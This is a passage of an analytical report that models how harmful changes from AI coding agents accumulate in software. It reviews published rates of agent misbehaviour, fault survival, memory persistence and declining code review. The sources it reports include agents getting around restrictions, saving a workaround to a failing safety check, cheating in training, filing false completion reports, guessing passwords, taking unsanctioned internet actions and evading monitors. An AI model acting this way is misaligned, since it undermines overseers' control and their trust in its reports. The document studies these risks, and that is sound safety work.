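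Share limits arise where people or programs rely on most of the system being right. A company might keep three copies of each record and trust whatever two of them agree on. If a random 10% of the entries in each copy are wrong, at least two copies will be wrong for 2.8% of records. If 30% are wrong, that figure rises to 22%. These percentages don't depend on the number of records.

If software has a tipping point like the lake's, its cause would determine whether it depends on the number of faults or the share of code that is faulty. The share would matter if agents copy whatever is common in the surrounding code, so the company could grow tenfold without getting closer to the threshold. If the cause is instead that overwhelmed staff stop reviewing, the number of faults would matter, and the same growth could push the company past the threshold unless it hired more reviewers.

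## How often an episode leaves a harmful change

How soon a company reaches either kind of limit depends on the harm rate, p, which the examples so far have mostly set at 0.1% for convenience. AI developers and outside testers have published several figures relevant to the real value, but they counted different things, such as alerts, attempts or incidents. Most of the figures concern agents that broke a rule or misreported their work to finish a task, rather than sabotage in pursuit of a hidden goal or ordinary coding faults, which studies of AI-written commits measure separately.

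### Alerts from the developers' own monitoring

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use. In March 2026, the company said it had checked tens of millions of runs over five months, according to the trade news site IT Brief UK. About 1,000 of them triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real run triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

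If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert for at most one run in 20,000, or 0.005%. An alert does not mean that the agent left a lasting change, since an agent can attempt something forbidden and fail. OpenAI also said that the monitor had caught every case that employees reported separately, as well as others. But employees can report only what they notice, so this doesn't show how often the monitor misses something well hidden.

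Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report released with the model in September, gives a similar figure for the company's internal use. Fable 5.1 got around restrictions to finish a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic had given the same upper limit for Claude Opus 5 in July.

At least one of these cases had a lasting result, because a near-final version of Fable 5.1 saved a way around a failing safety check in a reusable instruction file that later sessions could have followed. Anthropic's automatic permission checks blocked three of the other actions described in the card.

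A completion is a single model response, and an episode can contain many. If an episode had 50 completions, each with an independent 0.01% chance of misbehaviour, the chance of at least one misbehaving would be about 0.5%. The true figure is probably lower, because bad completions may cluster in the same episodes. Still, Anthropic's 0.01% and OpenAI's 0.005% are not directly comparable.

Deliberate concealment seems to be rarer. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, monitoring found clear cover-ups by earlier versions of that model in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none by the final version. Anthropic warned that the rate might be higher in other kinds of use.

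OpenAI has published a comparison for its newest model, but no rate. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that drop could reflect missed misbehaviour, because OpenAI also found Astra less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read. If a monitor hypothetically caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean the two models misbehaved about equally often. However, OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better at staying within its authorised limits.

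### A cyber test on the open internet

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much higher rate in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 runs (8.2%), an agent took action on the live internet that went beyond the test. AISI counted 19 such actions.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in one run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other models in none of their 44 runs.

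In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, and a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. However, one agent left accounts and other material online, and later agents in the same evaluation found and used them. AISI then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. Because one episode affected later ones, the runs were not independent, and the 8.2% is even less certain than the small sample alone would suggest.

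The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous actions. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

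### Rates during training

Developers also screen the episodes in which a model learns by trial and error. Anthropic did this for Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Anthropic used one classifier to find episodes where the model cheated successfully, meaning that it took answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials and was rewarded for it. This happened in about 0.06% of episodes on a large family of coding tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models.

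Attempts were far more common. On tasks given to both Mythos 5.1 and other recent models, the classifier flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. Anthropic cautions that whether such an attempt is bad often depends on context.

Another classifier looked for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. It flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes on shared tasks. Anthropic designed it to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rate of misleading reports is presumably higher. Of Anthropic's measures, this one comes closest to capturing the kind of false report made about the 80 files.

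None of these training figures measures how many harmful changes outlasted an episode. But training can have a lasting effect, because a model rewarded for cheating may learn to cheat. Anthropic found that about half of its computer-use training environments either encouraged cheating or made it possible. The company removed those environments from future training runs until it could improve them.

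### Incidents without a total

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has collected 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws on a mixture of sources:

| Where the incidents came from | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

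METR picked the 18 incidents from its own tests because they seemed the most interesting of more than 100 successful cheats. For the public cases, an AI agent searched published documents, and METR included every individual incident described in enough detail. Anthropic may therefore have a large share because it publishes more, rather than because its models behave worse.

Nobody knows how many episodes the 44 incidents came from, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. METR scored the incidents for overreach and deception, but not for whether any changes lasted. In 25 incidents the agent both overreached and deceived someone, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. But METR notes that companies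 may have missed or withheld worse incidents.

Everyday misbehaviour may be much more frequent than any of this suggests. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes a researcher's experience, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 "pretty consistently" left parts undone and then claimed to have finished. On very difficult tasks that ran for a long time without supervision, agents commonly cheated, and they did not make this clear in their results.

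These false accounts can outlast the episode. Agents that continued the same project often failed to mention the earlier cheating, partly because misleading write-ups had convinced them that the work was sound.

The researcher gives no counts, and says that hard tasks that are difficult to check make such problems unusually common and visible. The behaviour may also have changed since then. The researcher gave about a 70% chance that it would be greatly reduced within a year, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 falsely claims to have completed tasks less often than its earlier models.

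### Why the figures differ so much

| Source | What counted | Out of | Rate | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* | Clear cover-ups | Claude Code transcripts | under 0.0001% | No figure |
| OpenAI, via IT Brief UK | Moderate alerts | Internal coding runs | about 0.005% or less | No figure |
| Anthropic, internal use | Getting around restrictions | Monitored completions | under 0.01% | At least one reusable file |
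| Anthropic, training | Rewarded cheating | Coding episodes | 0.06% | No figure |
| Anthropic, training | False final reports | Episodes on shared tasks | 0.18% | No figure |
| AISI | Unsanctioned internet actions | Test runs | 8.2% | Accounts and material that later agents used |
| Anthropic, training | Attempts to cheat | Episodes on shared tasks | about 20% | No figure |

The highest rate in the table is at least 200,000 times the lowest. Much of this difference comes from what each rate counts. For example, attempted cheating during Mythos 5.1's training was over 300 times as common as rewarded cheating, although the two rates don't cover exactly the same tasks.

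The task matters just as much, because an agent that has a legitimate way to finish its task has less reason to look for another. On a fixed set of older training tasks, Anthropic's classifier never caught Mythos 5.1 misusing login details. But when Anthropic gave the model computer tasks behind a login screen without supplying a password, it tried to guess the password in every run.

Permissions help explain why Mythos 5 did so badly in AISI's test. In Anthropic's internal use, it got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, a rate comparable to that of Opus 5. In AISI's test, with open internet access and without the usual filters, it went out of bounds in 21% of runs. Some of the gap could come from counting completions in one case and runs in the other. A run with 2,000 completions, each with an independent 0.01% chance of misbehaviour, would have an 18% chance of including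 misbehaviour. But Anthropic saw nothing comparable in severity to the actions AISI recorded.

Monitors also miss some incidents. An outside partner testing Fable 5.1 found that in one of thousands of trials, the model had read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its records and found that an earlier model, Fable 5, had done the same unnoticed. Neither model changed anything outside the test, so these were not harmful changes in the sense used here. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own evaluations, caught several recent incidents.

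### What the range does to the inflow

The next table uses some of these rates in the invented company's equations, on the assumption that each flagged episode made exactly one harmful change. The company still runs 10,000 episodes a day, stops 40% of harmful changes in review and removes 2.16% of the stock a day.

| Harm rate | Inflow per day | Ceiling of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.3 | 14 |
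| 0.06% | 3.6 | 167 |
| 0.1% (the earlier assumption) | 6 | 278 |
| 0.18% | 10.8 | 501 |
| 8.2% | 492 | about 22,800 |

If the point of no return is 400, the company stays below it on average when the harm rate is below about 0.14%. Some published rates are higher than this and others are lower, so they don't show whether such a company would be safe.

An operator could turn an alert rate into a rough harm rate with

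p = alert rate × share of alerts that reflect a real, lasting change ÷ share of such changes that trigger an alert

Suppose that 0.005% of episodes trigger an alert and that one alert in five reflects a real, lasting change. If the monitor catches half of such changes, p is 0.002%. If it catches one in ten, p is 0.01%. For p to reach the 0.1% assumed earlier, the monitor would have to miss 99% of them. That would be very poor performance on obvious rule-breaking, but it is more plausible for mistakes the monitor was not designed to detect.

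A small group of dangerous episodes can also account for most of the harmful changes, even when the average harm rate is low. Suppose that 99% of the company's episodes are routine, with a harm rate of 0.01%, and that the other 1% resemble those in AISI's test, with a harm rate of 8.2%. The overall harm rate is then about 0.09%, and the risky 1% account for 89% of the harmful changes. If the company measured only its routine work, it would underestimate its overall harm rate by a factor of nine.

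### Whether the risk changes during a task

A harm rate per episode also depends on how long episodes last. Nobody has measured how the risk of misbehaviour changes during a task, but researchers have studied the risk of failure.

Toby Ord's 2025 paper, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. It measures the length of a task by how long a person would need for it. Ord supposed that a task is a chain of small steps and that the agent has to get every one right. If the risk of failing is the same for each minute of work, then

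chance of success = 2^(−t/T)

where t is the length of the task and T is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. An agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks.

Ord checked the constant-risk model against METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and an 80% rate on 15-minute tasks. The constant-risk model predicts 19 minutes for the 80% rate, which is within the margin of error.

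Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution. It adds a number, here called w, that lets the risk change over time:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/T)^w)

The risk per minute is constant if w is 1, as in Ord's model, and falls as the task goes on if w is less than 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The table shows what different values of w would mean if each worker succeeded at half of all one-hour tasks.

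| Length of task | Constant risk (w = 1) | Falling risk (w = 0.6) | Human value (w = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A falling risk of failure therefore makes long tasks more promising and short ones less reliable. Hamilton suggests that people may be better than agents at correcting their errors as they go. But Zhao showed that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curves. METR's original curve also fits the data about as well as Hamilton's Weibull curve. The two give very different estimates for rare failures. Ord notes that the longest task an agent can do with 99% reliability is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's.

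Suppose, purely as an illustration, that harmful changes followed one of these patterns and that a one-hour episode had a 0.1% chance of leaving a harmful change. If the risk were constant, an eight-hour episode would have a 0.8% chance, the same as eight one-hour episodes together. If w were 0.6, the eight-hour episode would have only a 0.35% chance, so splitting the work into one-hour episodes would more than double the chance of a harmful change.

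The pattern would also affect how much the inflow grows as agents take on longer tasks. If the company's episodes doubled in length and their number stayed the same, the inflow would rise from 6 harmful changes a day to 12 under constant risk, or to about 9.1 with w at 0.6. In both cases the ceiling would rise above 400, even though the agents were no worse at tasks of any given length.

For misbehaviour, the risk might even rise during a task. Redwood Research found that Opus 4.5 tended to skip work near the end of its context window and claim it had finished. In AISI's test, agents kept looking for other ways to succeed when the task proved difficult. If w were 1.5, the eight-hour episode would have a 2.2% chance of a harmful change, and shorter episodes would be safer. A company that chose its episode length based on Hamilton's results could therefore make harmful changes more likely.

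Misbehaviour also differs from failure because an agent that has made one harmful change can carry on and make another. These formulas give the chance of a first event, after which the attempt is over. In AISI's test, the 10 runs that went out of bounds contained 19 unsanctioned actions, an average of 1.9 per run. If the company's harmful episodes also averaged 1.9 harmful changes, its inflow would be 11.4 harmful changes a day instead of 6, with p still at 0.1%.

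## How long harmful changes last

The harm rate determines how many harmful changes enter a system, but the number present in the long run also depends on how long they last on average. The best evidence on how long changes last comes from public code, where researchers can follow each line through its saved versions. Some of these studies track ordinary faults and others track edits of any kind, but none measure how long deliberate sabotage lasts.

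### Faults in AI-written commits

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 302,579 commits, or saved batches of edits, that five AI coding assistants wrote or helped to write in 6,299 public projects. The researchers checked the files just before and just after each commit with static analysis, which looks for faults without running the code. They attributed an issue to the commit if it appeared only afterwards, on a line the commit had changed. They then looked for the same issue in the latest version of the project.

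At least one new issue appeared in 9.1% of the commits. Most issues (89%) were code smells, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. About 0.5% of commits added a correctness issue, such as an undefined variable, and 1.7% added a security issue. Both figures are well above the 0.1% harm rate assumed for the invented company. But they are rates per commit, not per episode, and some of the security issues were patterns that become dangerous only if other code changes.

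The AI commits also cleaned up older code. They removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed.

Of the 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version. How long an issue lasted varied widely. In one project, the maintainers fixed a careless error handler within hours, while in another, an undefined variable lasted 42 days. In December 2024, an agent wrote a network request with no time limit, and it was still there when the researchers looked.

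| Age of the issue | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 issues by hand. About 86% were real faults, and the software had correctly labelled 85% as present or gone. It missed 19% of the surviving issues and wrongly counted 12% of the others as surviving. If those rates held for the whole data set, the true share of survivors would be about 16%. But 13% of the "present" labels and 17% of the "gone" labels were wrong, and if those rates held instead, the true share would be about 33%. The two estimates differ because nearly half of the issues in the sample survived, compared with less than a quarter overall.

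It is also unclear whether 22.7% is high. Liu and colleagues did not measure human-written code in the same way, because developers often use AI without leaving a record. They cite earlier research that found code smells can remain for a long time in human code too.

### What a flat table could mean

Far more issues survived in the older groups in the table than would have if issues disappeared at a constant rate. Assuming that issues arrived evenly over the three months, the youngest group's survival rate of 21.3% would imply a half-life of about two weeks. At that rate, only about 0.2% of the issues in the next group would remain, but 28.2% did.

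One explanation is that most issues disappear within days and the rest hardly disappear at all. Suppose that a share f of harmful changes is durable, with a mean lifetime of L₂ days, and the rest have a mean lifetime of L₁ days. The long-run stock is then

S = λ[(1 − f)L₁ + fL₂]

Suppose also that 20% of the invented company's harmful changes are durable and that the others last two days on average. With the usual inflow of 6 a day, the stock includes about 10 short-lived changes. The next table shows the results for three half-lives of the durable changes.

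| Half-life of durable changes | Still present at 6–9 months | Stock after a year | Long-run stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13% | 326 | 642 |
| 4 years | 18% | 412 | 2,537 |
| 10 years | 19% | 433 | 6,329 |

As in the earlier example of mixed lifetimes, fast removal at first would hide a large long-run stock made up almost entirely of durable changes. Fixing the short-lived changes twice as fast would lower that stock by only about 5. If durable changes had a four-year half-life and the company halved the share of changes that became durable, the long-run stock would fall from 2,537 to 1,275.

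The table also shows that a year of data reveals little about the long run. Half-lives of four and ten years give almost the same survival rate after nine months, but the long-run stock of harmful changes is 2.5 times as large with the ten-year half-life.

The flat table does not prove that such a durable part exists. Liu and colleagues compared age groups with different projects, tools and mixtures of faults, rather than following one batch of issues as it aged. The same figures could arise if each issue's chance of disappearing stayed constant as it aged but was higher for issues introduced more recently. The half-life would then have to be about two weeks in the youngest group, ten weeks in the next, three months in the third and at least four months in the oldest. Such a steep improvement in less than a year seems less likely than a mixture of short-lived and durable issues, but the data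 cannot rule it out.

Some issues that disappeared quickly may not have been repaired. The researchers collected commits from every branch of a project, so issues in an abandoned branch could have counted as gone without ever having entered the main version. An issue also counted as gone if somebody deleted the file containing it.

### How soon people change agents' code

Other studies follow every line that an agent adds, whether or not it contains a fault. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines in 215 projects until the end of 2025 and recorded when somebody first changed or deleted each one. The lines came from 2,794 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) that the projects had accepted, about half of them from agents and half from people.

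The study compared agent and human lines in the same project using a hazard ratio. A ratio of 1 means both kinds of line are equally likely to be changed at any moment, and a lower ratio means agent lines last longer. When each pull request counted equally, the ratio was 0.83. By the end of the study, 28.0% of the agent lines and 34.5% of the human lines had changed.

When each line counted equally, the ratio was 0.91 and the difference was no longer statistically significant. A few huge pull requests dominated this result. One supplied 42% of all the lines from Devin, an agent that works with little supervision. Counting lines equally shows what happens to most of the code, but not to a typical contribution, which is better measured by counting pull requests equally. A company concerned with all its code would want both measures, since one huge faulty contribution could matter more than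 a hundred small sound ones.

The difference also took time to appear. In the first two weeks, agent lines changed at 1.01 times the rate of human lines. After 90 days, they changed at 0.65 times the human rate. Agents' code therefore did not seem disposable, though the comparison is uncertain because many of the agents' pull requests were more recent than the human ones.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and estimated an average ratio of 1.11, which was not significantly different from 1 (plausible range 0.85 to 1.45). The ratio varied widely between projects. Agent lines tended to change sooner, relative to human lines, in projects that accepted more pull requests without review.

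Some of this disagreement comes from the methods. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed the earlier data in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more of these analyses than chance would explain. For Devin, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that people changed its code sooner than human code when every line was treated as independent. Only 3 did after allowing for lines in the same project often changing together, which is no more than chance would produce.

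### Long-lived code and long-lived faults

Code that goes unchanged for a long time saves developers work if it is sound, but if it is faulty, the fault has longer to do damage. The hazard ratio for all lines combines sound and faulty code, so it doesn't show which kind is lasting. Agent code might last because it works well, because it sits in files that nobody uses, or because developers don't understand it and are afraid to touch it.

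The reasons for later changes are more informative. In Xia and Miller's data, lines of code written by agents received corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, at a rate 49% higher than lines written by humans. Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Agents' code also triggered 14% more security warnings per line than human code, and its rate of serious warnings was 51% higher.

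A higher rate of bug fixing does not mean that agents' faults last longer. If 8% of agent lines and 5.4% of human lines were faulty, and people fixed half of each within 180 days, this would produce the figures of 4.0% and 2.7%. The figures would be the same if 8% of lines in both groups were faulty, and people fixed half of the agents' faults but only a third of the human ones in that time. In that case, the agents' faults would last less time. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to know how many faults nobody had found.

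Even the higher rate of bug fixing is in dispute. In their follow-up, Rahman and colleagues used language models to classify why people had changed each piece of code and corrected for the models' errors. Bug fixes made up about 24% of the changes to each of agent code and human code. When they applied Xia and Miller's study design to their own data, the result for corrective changes depended on how they classified the commits. However, Xia and Miller's classifier agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 100 commits, so a poor classifier may not explain the original result.

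### When a line counts as gone

How long a line of code lasts is hard to measure because standard tools treat a line moved to another file as a deletion and a new line. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, followed 32.5 million lines in 120 projects and tried to match each deleted line with a moved or edited version elsewhere. The median lifespan was 1.3 years if moving or editing a line counted as its end, and 3.0 years if only deletion did.

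A fault can survive an edit to the line that contains it. If an agent forgets to check a user's permission and somebody later renames a variable on that line, a study that treats any edit as the end of a line's life would stop counting there, although the fault remains. A programmer can also remove the fault without changing that line, by adding the missing check a few lines above.

Ordinary turnover matters most for faults that nobody notices, because they disappear only when later work happens to remove them. Successful sabotage would presumably go unnoticed in this way. The earlier calculations assumed that rewriting removes half of any batch in 60 days, which is much shorter than these medians. The next table shows the maximum stock of harmful changes at the company for different removal rates, assuming each rate stays constant and the usual 6 harmful changes are added a day.

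| Half of a batch disappears through rewriting in | Ceiling if staff also repair 1% of the stock a day | Ceiling without repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 278 | 519 |
| 1.3 years | 524 | about 4,100 |
| 3.0 years | 564 | about 9,500 |

If code is rewritten at the slower rates, the stock of harmful changes would pass 400 even with the staff's repairs. These rates are not a forecast, because a company that runs 10,000 agent episodes a day may well rewrite its code faster than these public projects did. But the 60-day assumption needs evidence from the company's own code.

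Lines also tend to disappear together. In Gurov's data, 45% of deletions happened when somebody removed a whole file, and another 19% when somebody cut more than a hundred lines from a file at once. An unnoticed fault may therefore disappear because a team abandons the feature containing it, but could stay for years if the team keeps that feature. Gurov's models could barely predict which lines within a project would disappear this way, but were better at predicting small local edits.

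Removal rates also differ between projects, with one near the top of the range removing lines at 12.5 times the rate of one near the bottom. This could help explain the flat survival table. Suppose two projects start with equal numbers of faults and remove them at 1% and 0.08% a day. After 180 days, about 84% of the remaining faults would be in the slower project, so the total would be falling much more slowly than at first.

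Gurov's method found only about three quarters of real deletions, which would make lines seem to last longer than they do. Six of the ten mistakes described in the paper were Gurov's own, including one that had led to the false conclusion that more than half of all lines are never deleted.

### Memories and skills that survive deletion

There is much less evidence about agents' memories. Researchers have tested whether information survives after somebody deletes its original record, but they have not measured how long a harmful memory typically lasts.

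The main difficulty is that harmful changes can leave traces in an agent's other records, as Wang and colleagues described for faulty rules. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) points out that summaries, stored outputs and learned skills can remain available after somebody corrects or removes their source. *OBLIVION* (2026) describes a similar problem with skills that an operator has withdrawn, which an agent might be able to rebuild from helper programs, memory entries or records of past tasks.

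In an experiment in *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting the stored record made no difference, and the information still appeared in the agent's answers, summaries, plans and temporary storage. Recomputing the parts that depended on the deleted record removed the information as completely as a full reset did, but required recomputing only about a ninth as much text.

Other tests found less leakage. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports an audit of agents that kept summaries of key facts. After the testers deleted only the original records, they could still extract roughly a fifth of the information word for word from the worst-affected part of memory.

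A repair can also fail if the information it removes is still stored somewhere else. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) tested methods for making a model forget chosen facts. On one model, the most effective method cut the recall score for those facts from 49.8% to 27.0%. But when the agent also had a lasting memory, it regained access to some of what the model had forgotten. Similarly, Tallam found that restoring an agent's old instructions did little while its saved notes remained.

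Deletion can work if it is thorough. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents spent 30 hours exploring a simulated world and writing down what they learned. One agent discovered it could make more building blocks by throwing a rock hard enough. When the researchers erased every mention of this technique from its memory files, the average number of towers it built fell from six to two, while its scores on the other three goals did not change. But the researchers knew exactly what to look for, and the owner of an agent with a faulty memory often would not.

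Harmful instructions can also pass from one version of an agent to the next. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system that rewrites its own agents. The researchers tampered with test tasks, which led the system to add an instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests. The experiment shows that such an instruction can persist, but because the attack was deliberate, it doesn't show how often one would arise by accident.

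Incomplete deletion could create the long-lasting part of the stock described above. Suppose that staff delete each false note after ten days on average, but one deletion in five leaves a usable summary. That summary lasts another 500 days because everyone believes the problem is solved. The false information would then last an average of 110 days (10 + 0.2 × 500), although the company would record an average of only ten.

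## How much is reviewed, how late, and whether repairs help

Faults can also last because nobody reviewed the change closely when it arrived. How closely people review depends on how many changes are waiting and how long each takes to check, and coding agents have affected both. The studies below follow ordinary software work, and none tests whether reviewers would catch an agent deliberately hiding a fault.

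### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest record of reviewers under this pressure. It covers 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a team has accepted). By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025.

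More developers were active by then, so the total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1. The number of people reviewing them rose by a factor of only 1.5, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The company coped by leaving much of the checking to AI tools.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
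| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. Almost all of the decline was therefore in reviews where a person commented.

These shares don't show how the counts changed, because the total number of pull requests was growing. The number that drew a human comment rose about 1.7 times, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

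In the earlier fixed-capacity repair model, the backlog grows without limit once inflow exceeds capacity. This company's review backlog did not grow that way, because changes could skip human review. A manager who watched only the length of the queue would have seen a problem in 2025 and what looked like a recovery in 2026, while a growing share of changes was skipping review.

### Two readings of a steady revert rate

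The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, though it might have risen if weaker review had let many more faults through. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues consider roughly stable.

One interpretation is that quality did not fall. Developers merged AI-written changes as often as other changes, although the AI-written ones were larger. In the week after merging an AI-written change, a developer was somewhat more likely than usual to submit a bug fix for the same project, but the likelihood of submitting a new feature rose by almost the same amount. The extra bug fixes therefore seem to reflect busier developers more than faulty changes.

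The other reading is that staff noticed a smaller share of faults. If 5% of changes were faulty before the surge and staff noticed and reverted half of them, the revert rate would have been 2.5%. It would have stayed at 2.5% if 10% of changes were faulty afterwards and staff noticed and reverted only a quarter of them. But the share of changes with an unnoticed fault would have tripled, from 2.5% to 7.5%. With 3.1 times as many changes overall, the number with an unnoticed fault would have risen about ninefold.

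He and colleagues treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out some loss of quality. The merge rate is weaker evidence of quality once the checks before merging have changed. The company's label for AI-written changes may have favoured safer ones, and its revert records would miss undiscovered faults and code that had become hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, more than new features did. The researchers did not have the company's list of reported bugs, so they could not tell whether those fixes were for old faults or new ones introduced by AI.

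The effect of the shift to automated review depends on how many harmful changes the AI reviewers catch. If a human review with a comment caught half of harmful changes and a silent approval caught none, human review would have stopped about 20% of harmful changes before the surge and about 10% after it. The extra automated reviews would make up for that loss if they caught more than about 15% of the harmful changes they examined, assuming that AI and human reviewers' misses were unrelated.

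That threshold is low, but meeting it would not keep down the number of harmful changes that get through. If the AI reviewers caught 30%, then 67% of harmful changes would get through instead of 76%. With 3.1 times as many changes and the same harm rate, about 2.7 times as many harmful changes would still get through.

This was one company, with unlimited AI tools and many new projects. He and his colleagues regard the company's gain in output as an upper bound, not an industry average. The strain on its reviewers may be unusual for the same reasons.

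### How many changes another person sees

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined merged pull requests in public projects from 224 organisations that do prominent AI work. They counted a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks. About 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI were reviewed, a share that barely changed between early 2024 and mid-2026.

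Pull requests with traces of AI were typically reviewed less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap depends on how projects are weighted. In March 2026, 72% of AI pull requests and 79% of the others had a review when each pull request counted equally. When projects were weighted by their number of core contributors, the figures were 77% and 76%. A few busy projects with light review can therefore produce the gap, even if most contributors work in projects that treat both kinds of change alike. Many AI tools leave no trace, so some of the "non-AI" changes were also written by AI.

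Review coverage was lowest among the accounts that submitted the most pull requests. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. In March 2026, only 24% of those accounts' merged pull requests had a human review. These accounts produced 12% of all merged pull requests in the study that month but 33% of the unreviewed ones. An average review rate can therefore hide a group of accounts whose changes mostly go unreviewed. The researchers defined this group by volume alone, so its low rate does not show how often people review AI-written code.

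Reviewers also commented less. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI pull requests and to 46% for other pull requests. Better or more repetitive code might need fewer comments, but a drop this large raises the possibility that reviewers were reading less carefully.

Two other studies report very different figures. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% in early 2026, about the same as the share for human pull requests. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else, compared with 19.8% of those by people working without AI.

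The table turns these results round to show the share that did receive attention.

| Study and kind of change | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bodkin and colleagues, March 2026 | 72% | 79% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, mid-2025 | under 50% | about 86% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, early 2026 | approaching 86% | about 86% |
| Gao and colleagues, submitted by a person working with AI | 21% | 80% |
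| Gao and colleagues, submitted by an AI agent's account | 98% | 80% |

Much of the spread may come from differences in who counts as the author. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a change, reads the result and merges it. The developer's reading can count as review by another person if the agent's account submitted the change, but it counts as authors checking their own work if the developer submitted it. This could explain the difference between the last two rows. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes receive either more or less independent review than human ones, depending on who is counted as the author.

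The rate at which harmful changes get through depends less on the label than on whether the second check is independent. The developer who wrote the instruction may have misunderstood the task in the same way as the agent and so see nothing wrong with the result, while a colleague might notice the mistake.

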